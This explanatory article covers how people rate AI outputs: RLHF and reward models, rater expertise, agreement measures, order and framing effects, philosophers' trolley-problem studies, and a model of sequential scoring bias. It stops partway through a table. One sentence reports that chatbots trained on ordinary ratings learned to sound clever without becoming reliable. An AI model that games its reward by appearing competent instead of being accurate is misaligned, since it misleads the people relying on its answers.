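# Who should evaluate AI outputs: rater expertise and order effects

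## How people evaluate AI outputs, and what can go wrong

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge what an AI system produces, such as a chatbot's answer, a translation, a summary or a legal memo. A rater (also called an annotator or evaluator) reads the output and records a verdict. Developers use those verdicts to train models, compare them and decide whether they are fit for use. An expert rater has recognised training or long practice in the output's subject. A lay rater has neither, and is often a crowdworker, someone who takes short paid tasks on an online platform.

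The rating an AI output receives can depend on who rates it and what that person saw beforehand. A doctor and a crowdworker, for example, may rate the same answer differently because one has more expertise. Ratings can also show order effects, which are changes in judgement caused only by the order in which people see the material. Expertise may not prevent these, since professional philosophers judging moral dilemmas have shown order effects much like other people's.

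### What the ratings are for

Many chatbots learn from ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Most recent reward models learn only from choices between two answers, according to *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). The reward model can pick up a tendency that raters share, such as favoring long answers, and pass it on to the chatbot.

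OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and several were fired for using AI to do the work, according to Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Recruiters now offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour for this kind of work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), AI companies paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields looks like, because chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. That spending makes most sense if expert standards differ from lay ones in ways that matter.

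Ratings are also used in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for measuring models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks based on real work in 44 occupations. For a public subset of 220 tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation ranked work by models and human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The ranking was blind, meaning that the raters weren't told who or what had produced the work. They may still have guessed, because some models had recognisable styles and one, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name.

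Safety tests also rely on human raters. For *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, experts scored one randomly chosen model answer per question. The researchers used such scores to tune an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a person. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.96 on factual criteria and at 0.78 on how the answer delivered the advice. Because the judge was tuned and checked against human scores, any faults in those scores would carry over to it.

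### Scores, rubrics and pairwise comparisons

In the simplest format, raters score each output on its own, say from 1 to 5. The score records how good the rater thinks the output is, but two raters who think equally well of an output may give it different scores, such as a 3 and a 4.

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a rater checks the output against. For a chatbot's answer about chest pain, one criterion might be "tells the user to call an ambulance". *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, has an average of 17 rubric items per task. A rubric moves part of the judgement from the rater to whoever wrote the list, so a lay rater using an expert's rubric relies partly on the expert's judgement.

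In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. The rater doesn't have to interpret a scale, but the result doesn't show whether either output is good. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) repeats the common view that raters agree more often on comparisons than on scores because comparing is easier.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested that view by having the same people score answers and choose between them. The 33 raters came from a graduate computer science course and had an hour of training. For each of 720 prompts, two raters judged two model answers. When raters chose directly between the answers (or declared no preference), the two agreed 59% of the time. When the researchers inferred the winner from separate 1–5 scores, the raters agreed 54% of the time. A rater's own scores and direct choices matched only 60% of the time. If a study collected scores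 from lay raters and choices from experts, a difference caused by format could therefore look like one caused by expertise.

### What counts as expertise

Researchers use the word "expert" for people with a credential such as a degree or licence, people with experience working in the subject, and people trained on the rating task. Trained raters learn a particular scale or rubric, such as what makes an error serious or what separates a 3 from a 4. A newly qualified lawyer has the credential but little experience, while a crowdworker who has passed a course in marking translation errors has only the training.

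Most projects combine experience requirements with screening, training or both. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation (the average was 14) and a strong résumé, followed by an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *Xpertbench* required three years of practice, a subject exam and a trial task reviewed by a senior expert. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, selected people by education, professional experience and familiarity with language models, then trained them on sample texts that were clearly good, clearly bad or borderline. If panels like these disagree with crowdworkers, nobody can tell whether experience, screening or training caused the difference.

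*Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation, had a pool of 35 professional translators and 82 assessors who needed neither a degree nor professional experience. Both groups received the same training materials, so unequal instruction cannot easily explain a gap between them. The way they were selected still might, since only the translators had to pass a test in correcting machine translations.

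In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), the "experts" are three professional text annotators, who worked alongside four research assistants. Readers often have little information about what a paper means by "expert". In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in research papers on language technology. The papers described the raters' expertise in 86.5% of tasks but their training in only 18.7%. Researchers may well have trained the raters for some of the other tasks without reporting it.

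How much expertise should matter depends on the task. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measuring agreement, James (2026) points out that specialists are often essential for legal texts, where they can settle ambiguities that other readers would misinterpret. For simpler work, such as deciding whether a review is positive, the pooled labels of lay raters can be highly reliable. James also warns that uniform panels of experts may agree closely because they share a bias.

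### Order, anchors, primes and frames

Several effects can change a rating while the output stays the same. The examples below are invented.

- An order effect is a change in judgement that comes only from the order of the material or the questions. A rater gives an answer 4 for accuracy when the accuracy question comes first, and 3 when a question about tone comes before it.
- A position effect is an order effect within one comparison. A rater prefers the left-hand of two chatbot recipes, and after the recipes change places the rater still prefers the left-hand one.
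- A sequence effect is an order effect across a series. A middling answer gets 4 after three terrible answers and 2 after three excellent ones.
- Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards a number or verdict that the rater has already seen. The screen shows an automatic score of 9 out of 10, and a rater who would have given the answer 6 gives it 8.
- Priming is the influence of an earlier, apparently unrelated cue. A rater who has just read a news story about a data breach marks down a chatbot for asking which city the user lives in.
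- A framing effect comes from wording that presents the same facts differently. A rater approves a chatbot that "answered 90 of 100 questions correctly" and rejects one that "got 10 of 100 questions wrong".

Question order can change a study's overall results. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, measured this on tweets rather than AI outputs. They randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of a task in which people marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Workers who judged their whole batch for offensiveness first called 59.0% of the tweets offensive, compared with 54.4% for workers who judged the whole batch for hate speech first. The tweets and definitions were the same. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired workers may have judged less well on the second pass.

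The effect also appeared, modestly, in classifiers trained on the labels. In two of the versions, workers answered both questions about a tweet before moving to the next. When the hate speech question came first, a classifier trained on their labels reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on other tweets) of 70.4%, compared with 68.1% when that question came second.

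Raters choosing the first answer more often than the second does not alone prove a position effect. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters preferred the first answer in 43% of cases and the second in 37%, but the first answers had also scored slightly higher when raters saw them one at a time, so they were probably just better. Showing each pair in both orders is a clearer test, which *EduBench* (2025) used on LLM judges with 200 pairs. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or showing each order equally often, which cancels order effects on average but does not remove the bias from individual verdicts. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a method for rating several translations at once, shuffles the documents and also lets raters go back and change earlier answers.

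### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent the scores are. The kind that matters most here is inter-rater reliability, which is how closely different raters agree when they score the same items. Validity is whether the scores measure what the researcher wants to measure.

Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused so heavily on agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

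Order effects can also make agreement between raters misleading. If every rater sees the outputs in the same order, that order may bias them all in the same direction, which raises agreement while making the ratings worse. Low agreement is also hard to interpret. Psychiatrists have agreed poorly when rating AI answers about mental health, which could reflect careless rating, a vague scale or real differences of clinical opinion.

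### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is much more common than the other, because they will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that two raters each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe.

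| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 70 + 10 = 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 80% of the answers safe. If they labelled independently, both would say "safe" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the answers and both would say "unsafe" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong, though no cut-off has universal support.

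The gap between percent agreement and kappa can be much wider. Kraus and Kroll compared two automatic filters that flag controversial questions before they reach a chatbot. The filters gave the same label to 87% of 7,795 questions, yet kappa was only 0.09. Nearly all the agreement was on questions that neither filter flagged. Of the 1,075 questions that at least one filter flagged, both flagged just 64.

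Weighted kappa measures agreement between raters, treating a disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev applied it to their raters' preferences and found agreement of 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for choices inferred from scores, so the apparent advantage of pairwise comparison nearly disappears under this measure.

Krippendorff's alpha (α) suits studies with more than two raters, missing ratings or numerical scales. It is calculated as α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Kraus and Kroll needed it when they asked 80 crowdworkers which questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, because each person saw only ten of the 50 questions. Alpha was 0.21, which indicates low agreement.

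A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. If they disagree on 60% of items and chance predicts 50%, α = 1 − 0.6/0.5 = −0.2. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) interprets such values as systematic disagreement. One rater may have reversed the scale, or two groups of raters may be applying opposite standards. Negative values can have other causes. Dsouza and Kovatchev got −0.69 on a subset of items they had chosen because the raters were far apart. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found a negative value for a category that almost never occurred and attributed it to that rarity.

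For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the items. Suppose these differences account for 60% of the variation, differences in raters' harshness for 20%, and random error for 20%. The ICC for a single rater is then 0.60. If only consistency matters, so that a rater who is always a point harsher does no harm, the differences in harshness are left out and the ICC becomes 60/80 = 0.75. If harshness counts but the scores of four raters are averaged, the 40% from harshness and error is divided by four, and the ICC is 60/(60 + 10), or about 0.86. All three figures describe the same ratings, so a reported ICC means little unless the reader knows which version it is.

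### Odds ratios and effect sizes

An odds ratio compares the odds of a yes-or-no outcome under two conditions. If raters choose an answer 60% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and 50/50 = 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5/1 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 means that position makes no difference.

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If experts give an average of 3.0 and lay raters 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8, then d is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

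## Moral philosophers and the order of trolley problems

Moral philosophers are useful for testing whether expertise protects people from order effects, because many of them have taught or argued about the same few dilemmas for years. In the most famous of these, the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push version, the bystander can stop the boxcar only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which kills him but saves the five. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

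One common explanation is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the man's death is a means, because his body stops the boxcar. In Switch, the death is a side effect, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, have twice tested whether the order of trolley problems changes philosophers' verdicts.

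### The 2012 study

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside academia. Besides trolley problems, they used cases about moral luck (a drunk driver hits a tree, or hits a girl) and about acts and omissions (snatching a drowning person's life vest, or failing to offer one). Some participants saw a pair of cases in one order, and others saw the pair in reverse.

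People were more likely to rate Push and Switch as equally good or bad when Push came first. Among philosophers, 54% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first and 73% when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, 53% and 68% for people outside academia, and 50% and 75% for philosophers with a PhD who specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it. Across all three kinds of case, the philosophers' order effects were no smaller than the other groups'.

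After the philosophers had seen all the cases, the researchers asked them whether using one person's death as a means to save several is morally better, worse or the same as causing it as a side effect. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the moral luck cases also came in an order that favored the same answer, the gap widened to 70% versus 28%. Among the ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets this as evidence that philosophers sometimes judge cases for the same reasons as everyone else and then find principles to fit their judgments.

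### The 2015 study

In the second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to shrink the order effect. They emailed people in American university departments that they had not contacted before, and kept only respondents with graduate degrees. That left 497 people with degrees in philosophy, 94% of them PhDs, and 921 with degrees in other subjects. Since both groups were highly educated, the comparison isolates philosophical training better than one with undergraduates would.

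Each person saw Switch and one other case, in random order. The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Like Push, Drop uses a death as a means, but it involves no physical contact. The ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to a reflection condition. They asked this group to weigh arguments for and against their first reaction and to consider how they would respond to variants of the case or other descriptions of it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. A philosopher who recognised Switch could easily have guessed that something like Push was coming, so experts had a good chance to avoid the order effect.

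| | Switch shown first | Switch shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of Switch, all participants | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Push and Switch rated the same, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch rated the same, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Pair rated the same, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Pair rated the same, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The average for Switch moved from the good side of neutral to slightly bad (d = 0.62). Push and Drop moved less, and in the other direction. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second (d = 0.18), and Drop went from 4.8 to 4.3 (d = 0.31).

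The researchers did not find smaller order effects among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect (77% of the philosophers), said they had held a stable opinion on them (40%), or claimed expertise in them (20%). The order effect was 30 percentage points for ethics specialists and 10 for other philosophers, but this doesn't establish that specialists are more susceptible. The analysis included only 99 specialists and was one of eleven such comparisons. The gap had a p-value of 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this large about 6% of the time. The results also provide no evidence that specialists are less susceptible to order effects.

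Reflection changed people's answers but left the order effect about the same size. The median time spent on the first case rose from 49 seconds to 98, and people in the reflection condition were less likely to rate the two cases the same (39% against 54%). However, fifteen seconds and an instruction to think are only a modest prompt to reflect, and a philosopher writing a paper might spend months on the same two cases.

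### Why Switch moves more than Push

A wish to be consistent can't fully explain the results. People who see Push first tend to call it bad and then call Switch bad too. People who see Switch first could be just as consistent by approving of both, but most still call Push bad.

*Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) traces the difference to the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, the action has two separate results. The boxcar misses the five, and it hits someone else, so a reader can think of the action mainly as saving or mainly as killing. In Push, the man's death is the only means of saving the five, so it is hard to see the action as a rescue without also seeing the killing. Reading Push first draws attention to killing, and this carries over to Switch. Switch draws attention to saving when it comes first, but readers can't then consider the saving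 in Push by itself.

Their first experiment reproduced the pattern in 172 people recruited online, using versions in which the bystander could save three people. On a scale where 6 meant that the bystander should certainly act, ratings for Switch averaged 4.40 when it came first and 3.51 after Push. The average for Push barely changed, from 2.40 to 2.45. Stories about a burning house, a shark and poisonous fumes gave a similar result, even when the two cases in a pair came from different stories.

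Wiegmann and Waldmann tested another possible explanation, that people change their minds about Switch because they are less sure about it than about Push. They raised the number of people saved from three to 1,000, which moved ratings of Push close to the middle of the scale and ratings of Switch closer to the top. If confidence were the cause, Switch should now have influenced Push. Push still lowered the ratings of Switch, and the reverse effect did not appear.

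The causal theory predicts that judgments about Push won't change at all when it follows Switch, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a small shift. An experiment with 172 people would usually fail to detect an effect of that size. The asymmetry is probably a matter of degree, and the causal theory explains most of it.

### What the study could have detected

In the 1–7 ratings, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no difference in order effects between philosophers and other academics for Switch, Push or Drop. This result would mean little if the study had been too small to detect a difference, but it had at least a 95% chance of detecting one that explained about 2% of the variation, which counts as small.

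Their test of how often people rated two cases the same was less sensitive than it looks. It had a 95% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.23 for the interaction, which measures how much the order effect depended on being a philosopher. But they coded each variable as +1 or −1, so the interaction has to be raised to the fourth power to compare the order effects in the two groups. The test therefore had a 95% chance of detecting a difference if the odds ratio for the order effect was about 2.3 (1.23⁴) times as large in one group as in the other.

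Suppose that putting Push first raised the share of other academics who rated the cases the same from 30% to 60%. The study would very probably have detected a difference between the groups if the share of philosophers rose only from 40% to 50%, but it could easily have missed the difference if their share rose from 35% to 55%. The order effect was slightly smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study therefore gives good evidence that philosophers aren't close to immune to order effects, but they could still have a modest advantage on this measure.

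### Lives saved and lives lost

The same participants then faced two problems modelled on an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them. Program B has a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody. An alternative wording describes the same programs by how many people will die. The other problem is similar but involves a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. Each participant saw one problem worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of deaths.

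In the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program when the wording counted deaths, and 32% chose it when the wording counted people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The framing effect was slightly larger for philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance. Most philosophers (62%) said they already knew about framing effects, but they were no less prone to them than the others.

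Order affected these answers too. In the second problem, the share choosing the risky program moved closer to 50% in every group. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compare this to anchoring, which also affects legal professionals when they see a number before deciding on a sentence.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the framing effect might be rational. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and likewise read a number of deaths as a minimum. The safe program would then reasonably look better when described in lives saved than in deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same wording should have had the same effect in the second problem, where people's choices moved towards the middle instead. They add that experts who know these puzzles should also know that the numbers are exact. They accept that some other rational explanation might work.

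Other research gives little reason to expect experts to resist framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts were more prone to these effects than college students. They also cite a meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger that found no significant difference between types of participant. Philosophical training may still improve other kinds of reasoning. Philosophers have done unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short mathematics problems with tempting wrong answers.

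### The result that did not replicate

In 2015, the order of the scenarios no longer had the expected effect on whether philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Of the philosophers who saw Switch first, 59% endorsed it, compared with 62% of those who saw Push or Drop first. In 2012, the figures were 62% and 46%.

The later study dropped the moral luck and omission cases, put the disease and meltdown problems before the question about principles, and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to the original and had not heard of earlier research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems. Their rates of endorsement were 55% and 54%, but that sample is too small to rule out a 16-point effect. The full group of 462 is large enough to do so. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 points in the original direction to 12 points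 in the opposite one, so an effect as large as the original was very unlikely under the 2015 conditions.

Philosophers' principles varied with which cases they had seen. Of those who saw Drop, 32% said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was morally better than doing it less personally, compared with 22% of those who saw Push. This suggests that examples can sway a philosopher's general views, but the evidence that the order of examples does so comes mainly from 2012.

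Even if order influences principles, philosophers may not be doing anything wrong. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, objected that philosophers are supposed to derive principles from their judgements about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle adopted this way could still be true. But the judgements behind it depend partly on which case came first, which the philosopher would never offer as a reason.

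### The expertise defence

These studies bear on a wider dispute about moral intuitions, which are immediate judgements about a case, made without working through an argument. Philosophers often use these intuitions as evidence for or against a moral theory. When experiments showed that irrelevant details could change them, some philosophers responded with the expertise defence, which runs roughly as follows.

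1. The experiments tested people without philosophical training.
2. Trained philosophers have different intuitions about the same cases.
3. Philosophers' intuitions are also better, because irrelevant factors influence them less.
4. The results from lay people therefore don't show that philosophers' intuitions are unreliable.

Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* cites the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's comparison with mathematics. Lay people have poor intuitions about infinite series, but nobody distrusts mathematicians for that reason. Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, however, doubt that philosophical training provides the kind of feedback that builds expertise. An ethicist who misjudges a dilemma may never find out, unlike a chess player, who may lose the game after misjudging a position. Horvath (2016) argues that it is better to test the defence directly, by comparing the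 intuitions of experts and lay people.

Until the early 2010s, the experiments largely tested untrained people. Researchers have since put many of the same questions to philosophers.

The claim that philosophers' intuitions are different has less support. In the 2015 study, philosophers rated Push and Switch as slightly less bad than other academics did, and they chose the risky programs a little less often. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, reported a much more striking difference. They gave 62 philosophers and 40 undergraduates a story in which soldiers will kill twenty captives unless a visitor shoots one of the captives. Some participants read that they were the visitor, and others that the visitor was called Jim. Among students, 19% thought they would be obligated to shoot, while 53% thought Jim would be. Among philosophers, 36% thought they would be obligated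 to shoot, while 9% thought Jim would be.

A version of Switch produced a similar reversal. Of 49 philosophers, 89% thought it permissible to flip the switch themselves and 64% thought it permissible for someone called John. Students in an earlier experiment showed the opposite pattern, with 65% for themselves and 90% for John. If these results are right, philosophers' intuitions are different from students' but no better. Tobia and colleagues concede that they tested philosophers in general, so one could still claim that ethicists are the experts. The results for ethics specialists in the 2015 study weaken that claim, at least for order effects.

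The defence depends mainly on the claim that irrelevant factors influence philosophers less. The best evidence for this is in Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They gave moral philosophers and lay people five moral scenarios, each in a positive or negative version. In one scenario, Carl can divert a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that Carl should do this. The claim ended by mentioning the five people saved in the positive version and the fisherman killed in the negative one.

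The choice of ending significantly affected lay people but not philosophers. Of the five scenarios, only the one modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's problem showed a significant effect among philosophers by the usual standard. Across all five scenarios, the wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Horvath and Wiegmann describe the shark result as a genuine advantage for philosophers, but it looks fragile. They said, when asked, that they hadn't corrected for running several tests and that a correction would make the shark effect non-significant, though they still expected it to replicate. Also, one group can easily show a significant effect and another a non-significant one even when the true effects are similar.

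Their study also casts doubt on the reversal that Tobia and colleagues reported. One scenario varied whether the participant or someone else was acting, and this made no significant difference in either group. Horvath and Wiegmann think the effect probably doesn't exist, because their study was large and another attempt to replicate the effect had failed.

In an earlier study, Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer looked at irrelevant options, extra choices that shouldn't change how people judge the existing ones. These options influenced moral philosophers too, so Horvath and Wiegmann list the study among the findings against the expertise defence.

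The evidence is consistent with a narrow version of the defence, in which philosophers resist some irrelevant factors but not others. Horvath and Wiegmann call this "cold comfort", because only an experiment can show which factors those are. For the same reason, a developer who hired ethicists as raters could not know without testing whether the order of the material still affected their judgments.

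### Could the change be rational?

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that order can matter for good reasons. Someone who reads Push may notice that Switch also involves killing a person, and may therefore judge Switch more harshly. They call this an updating effect. They call an effect a genuine ordering effect only if it remains when people give their judgement after seeing all the cases. Most studies of philosophical cases, including the main trolley studies here, collect a rating after each case, so they can't easily separate the two effects.

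Schwitzgebel replies that specialists are unlikely to learn anything from a few lines about a problem they already know. This is a strong answer for the 77% of philosophers who were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine, although reading a case can remind people of a consideration without teaching them anything. Schwitzgebel also points out that the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect came after all the cases, so the 2012 result counts as an ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. But that result failed to replicate, which weakens this second reply to the objection.

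Horne and Livengood also warn that order affects perception, memory and reasoning, so if every judgement sensitive to order were untrustworthy, people could trust almost nothing. Schwitzgebel agrees that this would be absurd and says the size and frequency of the effects are what matter. In these two studies, order typically changed opinions by 10 to 20 percentage points, and it did so in every type of case the researchers tried.

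### Stable opinions

Rini raises a different problem, which is that philosophers and lay people are doing different tasks. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years shouldn't need to form a new intuition about it. Peter Singer, for example, has argued for decades that people who would save a drowning child should also help the distant poor. If a survey asked him about this, he would presumably recall a settled answer, and the order of the questions shouldn't change what he remembers. Lay people have to think about the case for the first time.

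Rini suggests that if philosophers still show order effects, many of them may never have settled on an answer, or may know that their answer varies. That needn't threaten moral philosophy. John Rawls thought that moral theory should rest on considered judgements, which are confident and stable over time, rather than on passing reactions. Rini adds that philosophers might be experts at using intuitions even if their own intuitions are no better than other people's. They might recognise a shaky reaction and leave it out of their theories. The 2012 result on principles counted against this idea, but it failed to replicate, so the question is now more open.

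Schwitzgebel and Cushman added the questions about familiarity and stable opinions to the 2015 study in response to an early version of Rini's argument. Philosophers who reported stable opinions were no less affected by order. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers are poor judges of whether their own views are stable. Rini isn't convinced, because people may not like to admit that their professional opinions are unstable, especially if they aren't told why they are being asked. Rini would prefer to test philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their own work and believe it is reliable.

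Schwitzgebel and Cushman would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson or John Martin Fischer, who both wrote extensively about such dilemmas, to change their verdicts because of the order of the cases. They still suspect that enough expertise would remove the effect, but say they haven't found how much is enough. The averages are also compatible with most philosophers being unaffected. Schwitzgebel answers that even a 20% chance of holding an unstable view is worrying when an argument depends on several such views in a row, and that a philosopher who resists order effects might be susceptible to something else.

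## Rating many items in a row

The philosophers in the trolley studies judged only a few short cases, while people who rate AI outputs may judge fifty or a hundred in a sitting. Sequence effects, in which earlier items change the ratings of later ones, can therefore build up over more items.

### Five circles in every possible order

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) studied these effects with a task that has right answers. Online workers saw five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and judged how large each was compared with the whole set. They chose one of ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, which the researchers converted to scores from 1 to 10. The workers knew there would be five circles, could earn a bonus for accuracy and couldn't change earlier answers.

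Five circles can appear in 120 orders, and each order went to two of the 240 workers. Every circle therefore appeared equally often in every position. If a circle's average score changed with its position, the order caused the change.

The average scores were closest together in the first position and spread out later. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, while the largest scored higher, but by a smaller amount. A worker who has seen one large circle doesn't know whether a larger one is coming, so it makes sense to avoid the top band at first, but by the fifth circle the worker has seen the whole range.

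Even when rated first, larger circles scored higher than smaller ones. The workers had seen sample shapes in the instructions, and they could reasonably assume that no circle would be bigger than the screen. Someone rating chatbot answers probably also starts with expectations based on other chatbots.

A second experiment showed how much earlier items can affect later ratings. Two groups of 25 workers rated ten circles each, and the last five were the same large circles for everyone. Workers who started with five small circles gave the large ones an average of 8.99. The other group started with the same five large circles and gave them an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second.

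### A model of cautious scoring

Wang and Pananjady's model uses an item's position in the series, t, and its relative rank, r, which is its place among the items shown so far, counting from the worst. The expected score is

score = r / (t + 1)

and the actual score also includes some random error. The first item always has t = 1 and r = 1, so its expected score is 1/2 however good it is. The second gets 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. The fifth can get anything from 1/6 to 5/6.

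A careful rater has good reason to score this way. Suppose an item is the best of four so far. On average, four items drawn at random divide the full range into five equal parts, so the best sits about four-fifths of the way up. Wang and Pananjady prove that if the order is random, r / (t + 1) gives the smallest expected squared error in estimating where each item will finally rank. The scores become misleading when someone compares an early one with a late one as if they were on the same scale.

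Changing the formula won't solve this. Suppose scores depend only on position and relative rank, and a higher rank earns a higher score at any given position. With four or more items, some order will still produce a wrong ranking, even without random error. The first item gets the same score in every order because the rater has nothing to compare it with. If the first item is the worst and the last is the second worst, a correct ranking requires the last to score higher than the first. If the first is the best and the last is the second best, the last must score lower than the first. To rank both orders correctly, a second-best last item would have to score lower than a second-worst last item, which contradicts the assumption that a higher rank earns a higher score.

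### Correcting the scores

Anyone who knows the position of each score can run the formula backwards. Suppose a rater who follows the formula exactly sees five chatbot answers in the order A, B, C, D, E. Their true ranking from worst to best is A, E, B, C, D.

| Position t | Answer | Score | Score × (t + 1) | Corrected ranking so far, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.50 | 1 | A |
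| 2 | B | 0.67 | 2 | A, B |
| 3 | C | 0.75 | 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | D | 0.80 | 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | E | 0.33 | 2 | A, E, B, C, D |

Sorting by the raw scores wrongly puts E below A. The correction multiplies each score by t + 1, rounds the result to a possible rank and inserts the answer at that place in the list. E's result is 2, so E goes in second from the bottom. Small errors don't change E's place, since a score of 0.40 would give 2.4, which still rounds to 2. But a score of 0.45 would give 2.7 and put E above B.

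Real workers made the same mistake when they saw circles in this order. Of 50 workers, 25 correctly remembered afterwards which was larger, the first circle or the last, but 16 of those 25 had rated them the wrong way round. When the researchers swapped the first and last circles, 47 of another 50 workers both remembered and rated them correctly.

An experienced rater already has some sense of the range. The model represents this with n₀ imaginary items that the rater saw before starting, which changes the expected score to r / (n₀ + t + 1). The larger n₀ is, the less the method changes the raw ranking.

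The correction did not always improve on the raw scores. In the main experiment with 240 workers, the raw scores already ranked the circles well, and the method overcorrected, especially when n₀ was small. It beat the raw scores in the experiment with the swapped circles. It also beat them in the ten-circle experiment when n₀ was 5 or 10, but made large errors when n₀ was zero. A developer would rarely know the right n₀ for each rater. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the corrected ranking as an extra check and having people review cases where it disagrees with the raw scores.

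### Rival explanations

Sequence effects can have several causes, and each predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What the rater does | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|---|
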